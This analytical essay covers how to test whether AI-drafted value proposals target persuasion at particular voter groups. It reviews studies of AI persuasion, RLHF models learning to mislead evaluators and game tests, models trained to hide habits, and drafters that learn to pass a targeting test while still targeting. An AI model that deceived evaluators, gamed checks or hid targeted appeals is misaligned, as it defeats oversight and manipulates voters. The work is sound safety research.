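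R Street prefers another measure, the share of notes that raters found helpful among those that reached a final verdict. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. But this measure leaves out notes that X's filter holds back because their support comes mostly from one political side. A writer with one broadly supported note and nine held back as one-sided would score 100%.

The results for political notes are more reassuring about balance. X published 15.8% of the AI notes and 5.7% of the human ones, and it publishes a note only if raters on both sides support it. A note can still meet that requirement while appealing more to one side than the other.

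A draft note can persuade people even if raters never approve it, and approval figures won't show that influence. Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a draft in which an AI account wrongly claimed that a video of a "No Kings" protest in Boston dated from 2017. Raters never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post he later deleted. Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025) reports that the same account had written 1,143 notes since the start of September, more than any other contributor, and that 174 of them had earned a helpful rating.

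### Data that would settle the question

Researchers could run some useful tests with only the public data. X's formula gives every note a lean, fₙ, so they could compare the leans of AI and human notes on the same post. They could also split Li and Bakker's 21,978 paired comparisons by the rater's position and test whether a link to Reuters lowers ratings more on the right than on the left.

These tests need many notes as well as many ratings. With the standard error of 4.6 points, Li and Bakker's data could reliably detect only differences of about 13 points or more between raters at −0.5 and 0.5. Detecting a 4-point difference would take about ten times as many notes, including some 17,000 by AI writers. R Street had counted nearly twice that many AI-written notes by March 2026, although they came from many different systems.

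X could also test whether training on ratings changes how much a writer's notes appeal to each side. On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer was allowed to submit a second note from Grok 4.20, which had no special training for Community Notes. X could compare how each group of raters rated the two models' notes, including the notes that the system deleted. Any difference could also come from the models' different instructions.

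None of these tests includes a plain version, such as a bare correction, for comparison. To add one, researchers would have to randomly assign raters to read an AI note, a human note or a bare correction of the same post, and estimate each rater's political position from earlier ratings. All three texts should cite the same sources and carry the same label. A second experiment could keep the AI note's wording and change only its sources. If the left-right difference appeared with Reuters but not with a source that both sides trust, the citation would explain it. If the difference appeared with both sources, and the AI note improved on the bare correction's ratings more on the left than on the right, the cause would be how the AI makes its case.

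## Persuasion that a comparison of groups does not show

A draft can win over many ratifiers without producing an uplift gap if it persuades every group about equally, as ordinary political arguments often do. This can also happen when a draft makes a separate appeal to each group and the appeals are about equally effective.

### How similarly groups respond to the same argument

*Persuasion in Parallel* (Coppock, 2021) argues from many randomised experiments that people in different groups respond to an argument in the same direction and by about the same amount. Republicans and Democrats may start far apart on immigration, but an argument for more immigration makes both slightly more favourable to it. A typical shift is about five percentage points, and a third to a half of it remains after ten days.

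Coppock concedes that effects are never exactly equal. He claims more firmly that arguments don't backfire by raising support in one group and lowering it in another. None of the experiments in the book showed this, though he notes that other researchers have reported cases.

One of Coppock's examples shows how loosely he uses "about the same". Some participants read an article by Rand Paul, a Republican senator, in favour of a flat tax, and everyone then rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 people recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points for Republicans and 0.54 for Democrats. Coppock calls this clear evidence of parallel persuasion, and both groups did move in the same direction. But the 0.59-point difference is about 10% of the scale's range and more than twice its standard error, so an interaction test would detect it. The article named its author's party, which may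 explain part of the difference. Among 518 policy professionals, the difference was smaller and could easily be due to chance.

Advertising experiments also can't rule out small gaps between groups. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 ads from the 2016 American presidential campaign on 34,000 people. The ads shifted voting intentions by 0.7 points on average. In one analysis, the effect was 1.1 points larger among Democrats than among Republicans, with a 95% interval from about 1 point smaller to 3 points larger. *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* corrects several figures but leaves unchanged the conclusion that no group responds dramatically. That conclusion is sound, but the data can't rule out gaps of the size that tailoring tends to create.

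Coppock makes an exception for group cues, which are messages about who supports a position. Learning that Republicans in Congress back a bill usually raises support among Republicans and lowers it among Democrats. A draft that advertised the backing of religious leaders might divide ratifiers in a similar way. Comparing groups is therefore better at catching appeals to loyalty than at catching arguments that work on nearly everyone.

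### How strongly current AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of AI persuasion so far, which compared AI systems with skilled people. It covers four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

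| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| AI systems | about 13 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

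The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they write. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that making more claims may make each person more likely to encounter the argument that persuades them, though their data can't confirm this. If they are right, a drafter could persuade people in every group by giving a long list of reasons, without knowing anything about the groups.

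In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus than the control group, and those who had talked with professional canvassers gave 6.6 points more than the control group.

When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

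*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertising in two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition, chatbots raised support by 20.3 points and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The comparison favours the chatbots because they typically wrote more than 600 words, while the video lasted a minute at most.

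If a drafter could raise approval by 13 points in every group, a proposal with 40% support in its plain version would pass with 53%, and the uplift gap would be zero.

### Whether AI persuasion varies between audiences

Hackenburg and colleagues also compared the AI systems with human persuaders in 49 subgroups defined by demographic, political and psychological traits. The AI's lead was significant in 45 of them. It differed significantly by only two of the 14 traits tested, prior opinion and knowledge of the issue, and was larger among people who initially agreed less or knew less. These results are limited evidence of equal uplifts across groups. If young people were easier for everyone to persuade, both the AI and the humans would do better with them, and the AI's lead could stay the same.

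Persuasion also varied with prior opinion in the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, where chatbots argued against each person's existing view. Depending on the model, people who had opposed a policy moved 17 to 26 points toward the chatbot's side, while people who had supported it moved only 8 to 12 points. The two groups heard opposite arguments, so the models may have argued better for the policies, which were the more liberal positions.

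Distrust of the drafter could also create a gap in approval. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) finds that AI models are less persuasive when people see the models as politically biased. The reduction was larger among Democrats than among Republicans, but the difference was not significant (P = 0.40). If only one party's supporters believed a drafter was biased, its draft might persuade them less even if its text targeted no one.

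A comparison of approval rates can also miss differences in who votes. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask people in the United Kingdom to sign real petitions on subjects such as facial recognition and child poverty. Talking with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in an experiment with 8,000 people and by 19.7 points in another with 9,950. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, but they increased signing mainly among people who already supported it.

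If voting is voluntary, a draft could therefore win by getting more of its supporters to vote. Suppose two equally large groups approve at 60% and 40%, so that equal turnout gives 50% overall. If the draft persuades 60% of the first group to vote but only 40% of the second, it gets 52% overall, even though nobody has changed their mind and both uplifts are zero. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a field experiment with a similar pattern, where social media campaigns had no average effect but mobilised some subgroups differently from others. An examiner who asks everyone in the trial to vote would miss this effect, so some readers of each text should be free to abstain.

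The trial should also use a real vote, not only a rating of agreement. In the first petition experiment, the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures (the correlation was 0.05).

### Training that makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied tasks where researchers could check people's approval against a right answer. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people are likely to approve. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote computer programs. People judged the models' work from before and after this training and had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

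Training raised approval by 6.0 or 9.4 points on the questions, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs, but the models became barely more accurate. Training with one of the rewards raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted from 41.0% to 65.1%. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to make consistent arguments for false conclusions.

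The models were small by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. But many ratifiers will also spend only a few minutes on a proposal. Values have no answer key, though a draft can still be wrong about facts or about what its rules would do. Wen and colleagues didn't compare groups of evaluators, but a habit that convinces evaluators in general could raise approval in every group.

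Researchers have since studied both the problem and possible remedies:

- *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which people's preferences teach a model to agree with them too readily.
- *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an extreme case from April 2025, when an updated version of GPT-4o praised a user who claimed to feel like a god and a prophet.
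- *RLHS* (2025) proposes training with simulated hindsight.
- *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses debate to discourage models from exploiting feedback given by other AI systems.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a tool used to check a model's internal activity for warning signs. The probe had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on these answers. Similarly, an examiner who tries out a test on deliberately targeted drafts may overestimate how well it detects targeting that a drafter learned from approval ratings.

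### Several appeals that cancel out

A draft might use three passages to defend the earlier rule that an AI system must never help track a person's movements without consent. One passage is about jealous partners, one is about employers who follow staff after work, and one is about burglars who watch for older people leaving home. The table shows how each passage changes approval in three age groups, in percentage points, assuming that the effects simply add up.

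| Passage | Under 35 | 35 to 64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jealous partners | +10 | −1 | −1 |
| Employers | −1 | +10 | −1 |
| Burglars | −1 | −1 | +10 |
| Whole draft | +8 | +8 | +8 |

Each passage appeals to one age group and slightly puts off the other two. With only the passage about partners, the draft would have an uplift gap of 11 points between the youngest group and the others. With all three passages, the gap is zero, even though the draft targets all three groups instead of one.

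Real appeals would rarely balance exactly, but a comparison of groups still would not reveal them if the remaining gap were too small for the trial to detect. A drafter that needs a majority in every group also has a reason to raise approval where it lags, which may bring the final approval rates closer together.

The examiner could give some ratifiers the draft with one passage removed. Voting clause by clause wouldn't help, because all three passages defend the same clause. Without the passage about partners, the uplift would be −2 points in the youngest group and 9 points in the others, which would show whom the passage persuades. Detecting that 11-point difference takes about 620 people in each combination of text and age group.

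### Drafters trained to pass the test

A drafter trained against a known test may learn to pass it while keeping the behaviour the test was meant to detect. If a developer penalises uplift gaps, the drafter can improve its score by dropping appeals to particular groups or by adding appeals until the uplift is equal across groups. The second option may also win more votes. In the example, if the age groups are equally large, the passage about partners raises overall approval by 2.7 points on its own, while all three passages together raise it by 8.

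The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how this can happen. The researchers rewarded the model for passing each problem's two simplest tests, because their evaluators tended to check programs with simple tests. The model learned to write partly incorrect programs that passed every test the evaluators devised. A zero uplift gap is therefore weaker evidence of fair drafting if the developer used the gap as a training target.

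### Checks that don't compare groups

The simplest additional check is the average uplift, which is how much more approval the draft gets than the plain version among all ratifiers. The examiner should report it alongside the gap. A draft with uplifts of 8 points in two equally large groups gains twice as many votes as one with uplifts of 8 and 0, but only the second has a gap. Detecting an average uplift of 13 points takes only about 450 ratifiers.

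A large average uplift may also come from useful facts, which the informed plain version can test for.

Someone other than the ratifiers should check the draft's factual claims. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones.

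Checking a draft's accuracy will miss persuasion that relies on selected truths or on no facts at all. In the conversations that Chen and colleagues analysed, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with changes of opinion, while urging people to act had the strongest association. These are only correlations, and people who were already changing their minds may have prompted the chatbot to suggest action. But they are a reason to examine what a draft leaves out and what it urges, as well as what it claims.

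When the examiner repeats the vote after a counter-argument, the level of approval matters as well as the uplift. Suppose 45% of every group approves the plain version and 58% approves the draft. After people read a strong case against the proposal, approval falls to 32% for the plain version and to 45% for the draft, which is where the plain version started. The draft therefore passes only when people hear one side. An examiner who checked only whether the uplift shrank would miss this and might think the approval was solid, because the uplift is 13 points in both votes.

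This test is fair only if the opposing case is as persuasive as the draft. AI systems out-persuaded elite debaters who had prepared for hours, so a paragraph from a volunteer may be too weak. The examiner could give an equally capable model the same space to argue against the proposal, and check that model's claims as strictly as the draft's.

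## Confirming a suspicion and deciding what to do with the proposal

A flagged uplift gap makes it more likely that the drafter aimed the proposal at some of its ratifiers. On plausible assumptions, one flag raises the probability only to about 50%, so the examiner needs more evidence before acting on it.

### How far a flag shifts the odds

Suppose 10% of proposals are targeted, and the test catches half of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among 1,000 proposals, the test flags 50 of the 100 targeted ones and 45 of the 900 others. Of the 95 flagged proposals, 50 are targeted, or about 53%. Of the 905 proposals the test does not flag, 50 are targeted, or about 5.5%.

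The same calculation works with odds:

- odds after a flag = odds before × (chance of a flag if targeted ÷ chance of a flag if not)

A 10% probability that a proposal was targeted means odds of 1 to 9. The test flags 50% of targeted proposals and 5% of others, so a flag multiplies the odds by ten, to 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53%. Suppose a second, independent check flags 60% of targeted proposals and 10% of others. If it also flags the proposal, the odds become 60 to 9, a probability of about 87%. If it doesn't, the probability falls to about 33%.

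All of these inputs are guesses. The table changes one at a time.

| Assumption | Targeted, after a flag | Targeted, after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 53% | 5.5% |
| 1% of proposals are targeted | 9% | 0.5% |
| 30% of proposals are targeted | 81% | 18% |
| The test catches 80% of targeted proposals | 64% | 2.3% |
| The test catches 8% of targeted proposals | 15% | 9.7% |
| The test wrongly flags 20% of the others | 22% | 6.5% |

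The 8% row roughly matches a trial with 1,000 ratifiers and a real gap of 3 points. Neither result from such a trial provides much evidence.

The share of targeted proposals that a test catches is hard to estimate, because nobody has a collection of drafts known to be targeted. In *AuditBench*, a study of other kinds of hidden behaviour, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models to have one of 14 concealed habits and not to admit it. An AI investigator, allowed ten guesses per attempt, identified the habit in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Assuming that a test catches half of targeted proposals is therefore not pessimistic, though a vote is a very different kind of test. Every model had a planted habit, so these results give no false-alarm rate.

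The 5% false-alarm rate is the most doubtful input because it covers only gaps that arise by chance. An untargeted draft can also produce a real gap, for instance when the groups start with different opinions, and a larger trial is more likely to flag it. With 33,500 ratifiers, the test would flag a real 3-point gap from an untargeted draft 80% of the time. One remedy is to flag a proposal only if the whole 95% interval lies above the gap that an untargeted draft might plausibly produce.

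A second check adds less if the same innocent cause can trigger both checks. For example, repeating the original vote with new people guards against chance but not against a difference in the groups' starting opinions. If the second check were only twice as likely to give a positive result for a targeted proposal as for an untargeted one, it would raise the probability of targeting from 53% to 69% instead of 87%.

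### Removing the suspect passages

The first check is to cut the passages that seem to appeal to the group and repeat the trial vote with new ratifiers. People who haven't seen the earlier votes should choose the passages, because those who have may pick ones that fit the result.

A language model can help, if the examiner words the request carefully. Islam and Goldwasser (2024), in *Post-hoc Study of Climate Microtargeting on Social Media Ads with LLMs*, had OpenAI's o1-preview guess the intended audience of 227 climate ads that had reached only one gender or one age group. It was right about 89% of the time. But the gender prompt told the model to choose male or female and not to answer "neutral". Given an ad saying that wind turbines create habitats for fish, the model answered "male" and explained that this might appeal to men who like fishing. A model given that prompt would name an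 audience for the plain version too. The examiner should allow the answer "nobody in particular" and mix in sentences from the plain version as a control.

The second worked case, where the uplift gap was 17 points, shows how to read the new vote. The results below are invented.

| Text | Group A approves | Group B approves | Uplift gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full draft | 70% | 68% | 17 |
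| Draft without the suspect passages | 56% | 67% | 4 |
| Draft without other passages of equal length | 69% | 67% | 17 |
| Plain version | 50% | 65% | |

The suspect passages account for 13 of the 17 points. The third row is included because any cut shortens the text, and one group might prefer a shorter text more than another does. Detecting a 13-point change takes about 450 people for each combination of text and group.

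It is best to remove all the suspect passages together first, and then one at a time. If two passages make the same appeal, cutting only one may change nothing because the other still makes it. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) describes something similar in a test of how a persuasion classifier responds when single words are removed from a conversation. Cutting a telling word such as "buy" sometimes had little effect, perhaps because the classifier could still infer the answer from the rest.

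Random assignment lets the examiner conclude that the cut passages caused the drop in group A. It doesn't identify what in them caused it. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, explain that features of language tend to occur together. Texts with factual errors, for instance, may also be more inflammatory, so a simple comparison can credit the errors with an effect that partly belongs to the tone. They define the isolated effect of a feature as:

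- the average, over many versions of the rest of the text, of (response with the feature − response without it)

The versions with and without the feature have to be otherwise identical. A passage about violent former partners, for example, may contain a statistic, a frightening story and a sentence addressed to women. The examiner can cut each element separately and repeat the cuts in several drafts. If group A's approval recovers when the statistic is restored, the passage was probably informing people. If it recovers only when the story is restored, fear is a likelier explanation.

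Replacing a passage is less exact than cutting it. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) notes that a candidate's biography can mention military service in many ways, so an experiment with one wording measures the effect of that wording as well as the effect of the service. Testing several replacements is therefore better than testing one. A person should also check any replacement that a model writes. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026), which edits texts by steering a model's internal representations, warns that steering is rarely "surgical" and will probably disturb related features.

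### Comparing drafts written for different audiences

Next, the examiner compares several drafts written with information about the ratifiers to several written without it, all from the same list of commitments. With five of each, if the information made no difference, the probability that all the informed drafts would show larger uplift gaps than all the generic ones is 1 in 252. With three of each, it is 1 in 20. The drawback is that every draft needs its own readers in both groups.

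One can compare the wording without involving any voters. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) audited how three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3.3 and Mistral-Large-2.1) write for different people. Each prompt asked for a 50-word message encouraging someone of a given gender and age group to support either fossil fuels or clean energy. The prompts for the first 48 messages gave only those details, while the prompts for another 1,320 also specified one of five American regions and a theme, such as patriotism or human health. Each model wrote one message for every combination, so any systematic difference between the messages for men and for women came from the gender label.

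Islam measured vocabulary, formality and emotion, and added up three features into a persuasion index. The first is the balance of verbs that present people as in control against verbs that don't. The second is certainty:

- certainty = (certain words − hedging words) ÷ (certain words + hedging words)

A message with three words like "will" or "must" and one like "might" scores 0.5. The third feature is the number of commands, multiplied by 0.1. The table gives average scores in the larger set.

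| Model | Certainty, for women | Certainty, for men | Index, for women | Index, for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All three models hedged more when writing for women, and each difference was statistically significant. The difference in the overall index was significant for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 but not for Mistral. All three models wrote less formal messages for young adults than for any other age group.

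Two of the broader claims in Islam's paper go further than the data. Islam concludes that messages for younger people were more assertive, but the index was highest for people aged 45 to 64 with GPT-4o and Llama-3.3, and for people over 65 with Mistral. Islam also says that adding a region and theme amplified the differences in persuasion, but didn't calculate the index for the 48 simpler messages because there were too few, so the two sets can't be compared.

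Some of the vocabulary differences are also cruder than an examiner should expect from a drafter, who would have to be subtler when writing one text for everybody. Words such as "brother", "guy", "lady" and "sister" were among the most distinctive because many messages addressed their readers directly ("Southwest sisters").

The design still adapts well to value proposals. The examiner gives the drafter the same commitments many times, changing only whether the ratifiers are described as mostly young, described as mostly old, or not described. If the drafter defends a privacy rule by citing job security to a young electorate and burglary to an old one, it is choosing its reasons by audience, so the examiner should compare the reasons as well as the style. Islam told the models whom to address and measured only their words. Such a difference therefore shows what a drafter is inclined to write,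 and the examiner needs the votes to tell whether it persuades anyone.

### What the drafter was trained on and could see

As a last check, the examiner reviews the drafter's instructions, any profiles or earlier votes it could read, the measure its training rewarded, and every version it submitted. If the drafter was rewarded for approval and could see approval by group, it had both the incentive and the means to target particular groups. A drafter without access to group data is less suspect, although training on anonymous votes can still reinforce an appeal to one group.

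Votes can't replace this inspection. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes simulated audits with different amounts of data, computing power and access to a model's internals. When auditors estimated how far a small model's average predictions differed between two groups, more data and computing power helped much more than access did. In another task, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a question the auditor hadn't asked. Auditors who saw only final answers did no better than guessing, however much data they had, but those who saw more of the model's internals did better. The models were simple classifiers, but the same problem could arise here. If a company lets the examiner test a cleaned-up copy of the drafter, a larger trial vote won't expose the substitution.

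Asking the drafter whether it targeted anyone is unlikely to settle the matter, even with a lie detector. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on the internals of large language models that had been told to lie. The detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Access to internals isn't always the best use of an examiner's time either. In the experiments by Sheshadri and colleagues, tools that read or altered a model's internal activity did worse than the best tools for prompting it. One planted habit resembles targeting: the model gave only positive feedback to researchers at the AI company Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. The investigator rarely found this habit by chatting. On two of the models, it succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts with a tool that made them write the user's side of a conversation.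 The tool worked because the models kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. An examiner could also have a drafter write comments from imaginary ratifiers and see whether one group keeps turning up. Planted habits may be easier to find than those a drafter picks up gradually from approval ratings.

Companies may not allow much of this. Goyal and colleagues describe the external investigation that followed when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face's systems in 2026. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. An organisation that plans to put AI-drafted values to a vote should therefore agree the terms of inspection before anyone has seen a draft.

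### Possible responses and their costs

In the example with 1,000 proposals, rejecting every flagged proposal would stop 50 targeted ones and lose 45 that weren't targeted. Rejecting only those that also fail a second check, which flags 60% of targeted proposals and 10% of others, would stop 30 and lose 4 or 5. Rejecting every flagged proposal therefore stops 20 more targeted proposals and loses about 40 more untargeted ones, so it makes sense only if adopting a targeted proposal does at least twice as much harm as losing an untargeted one. Rejection also discards commitments that people may really want. It is easiest to justify when the plain version lacks support, or when the drafter misled people about what the rules would do.

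*Adopting the plain version* keeps the commitments and drops the advocacy. It is the natural choice if the plain version meets the approval rule. In the second worked case, that version had 57.5% support overall but only 50% in group A. But this option removes useful reasons along with manipulative ones. An AI system trained on the text would also have to apply the rules without an explanation of their purpose, which could matter in situations the rules don't cover. The informed plain version, which keeps the relevant facts, avoids some of these problems.

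A new draft written without group data can keep the reasons. But it may also overlook a group's real concerns, and a drafter that learned its appeals in training can repeat them without the data. The new draft must also be tested, and each redraft gives a targeted proposal another chance to pass. If the test catches half of all targeted drafts, a drafter that keeps targeting has a 75% chance of getting at least one draft through in two attempts and an 87.5% chance in three. The examiner should limit the number of redrafts in advance and report how many there were.

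If the organisation instead requires a majority in every group, strong approval in one group can no longer make up for the lack of a majority in another. However, the models of persuasion suggest that the drafter would then focus on persuading the most reluctant groups. The rule also blocks many proposals that people support. For example, if true support is 52% in each of five groups and 200 randomly chosen members of each group vote, the chance that all five samples produce a majority is only about one in six.

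*Delaying the decision and voting again* is useful when the draft's effect is likely to fade. A month may be too short, because Hackenburg and colleagues still found much of GPT-4o's effect after that time. Several months would be better, although in the experiments with expert persuaders, a small effect of the AI on policy opinions was still detectable by then. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a new donation decision about four and a half months after their conversations with AI or canvassers, and found no detectable effect of either.

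At the second vote, ratifiers should read the plain version, because rereading the draft would influence them again. As in the trial, they should cast real votes and not just rate their agreement. Waiting means the AI system runs under its old rules, or none, for several more months.

A warning printed beside the draft would be cheaper than any of these, but warnings did little to weaken matched political ads.

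After a single flag, the reasonable course is to postpone the binding vote and check the suspicion by removing the suspect passages. If the check also points to targeting, the organisation can adopt the version without those passages if it has enough support, or allow one redraft if it doesn't. Requiring a majority in every group works better as a rule set at the start than as a penalty, because changing the approval rule after a trial exposes the organisation to the accusation that someone chose the new rule for its result.

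### Who should hold the group data

Testing for uneven persuasion requires records of each ratifier's age, politics or moral values, which text they read and how they voted. A drafter could use the same records to learn what persuades whom. The company that built the drafter is therefore the wrong party to hold them, even if it promises to keep them away from the model.

An independent body could hold the records. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) reviews such arrangements in tests for discrimination and notes that they need high response rates when people share their details voluntarily. If 40% of ratifiers declined, detecting a 5-point gap would take 20,000 ratifiers instead of 12,000, and those who declined might be the people a draft had targeted. Auditors already find it hard to get enough people in each subgroup, according to *Access Denied* (2025). Giving the records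 to another organisation also creates another place from which someone can steal them.

Splitting the records reduces that danger. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) describes a system for monitoring recruitment software in which no company sees an applicant's protected traits. Applicants may give these to a trusted third party, which turns each answer into a number and splits it into secret shares. In a simplified example, it could split the number 1 into 58 and −57, and the answer could be calculated only by using both parts. The recruiter holds the hiring outcomes, and the two parties jointly compute the differences between groups without exchanging their records. Applicants who decline get a dummy value, so the recruiter can't tell who took part.

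For a trial vote, the company could hold the votes while the third party holds the voters' traits. The third party would also have to assign the texts, because assigning them randomly within each group requires knowing who belongs to it. The joint calculation would produce approval rates for each text and group, and nothing about any one person.

This still relies on the third party. *Verifiable Fairness* (2023) assumes that the auditor may be untrustworthy too, so it keeps the auditor's data encrypted and lets outsiders check the calculation, but it also assumes that the audited system supplies honest data. *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) addresses a later risk, that an auditor who keeps real records for future audits becomes a target for hackers. It proposes keeping artificial records that imitate the real ones, made so that no single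 person's data has much influence on them. The noise this adds could hide a gap of a few points, particularly in a small group, so the examiner should run the main test on the real data before deleting it.

None of these methods protects the results. A developer who learns that certain passages raised approval by 14 points in group A but only 1 point in group B knows how to write for group A next time, even without seeing any ratifier's record. Before the binding vote, the examiner can give the developer only the verdict. Afterwards, the public has a good claim to see the approval rates and their margins of error. The effects of individual passages are more useful to a drafter than to a voter, so a second examiner could check those in private.
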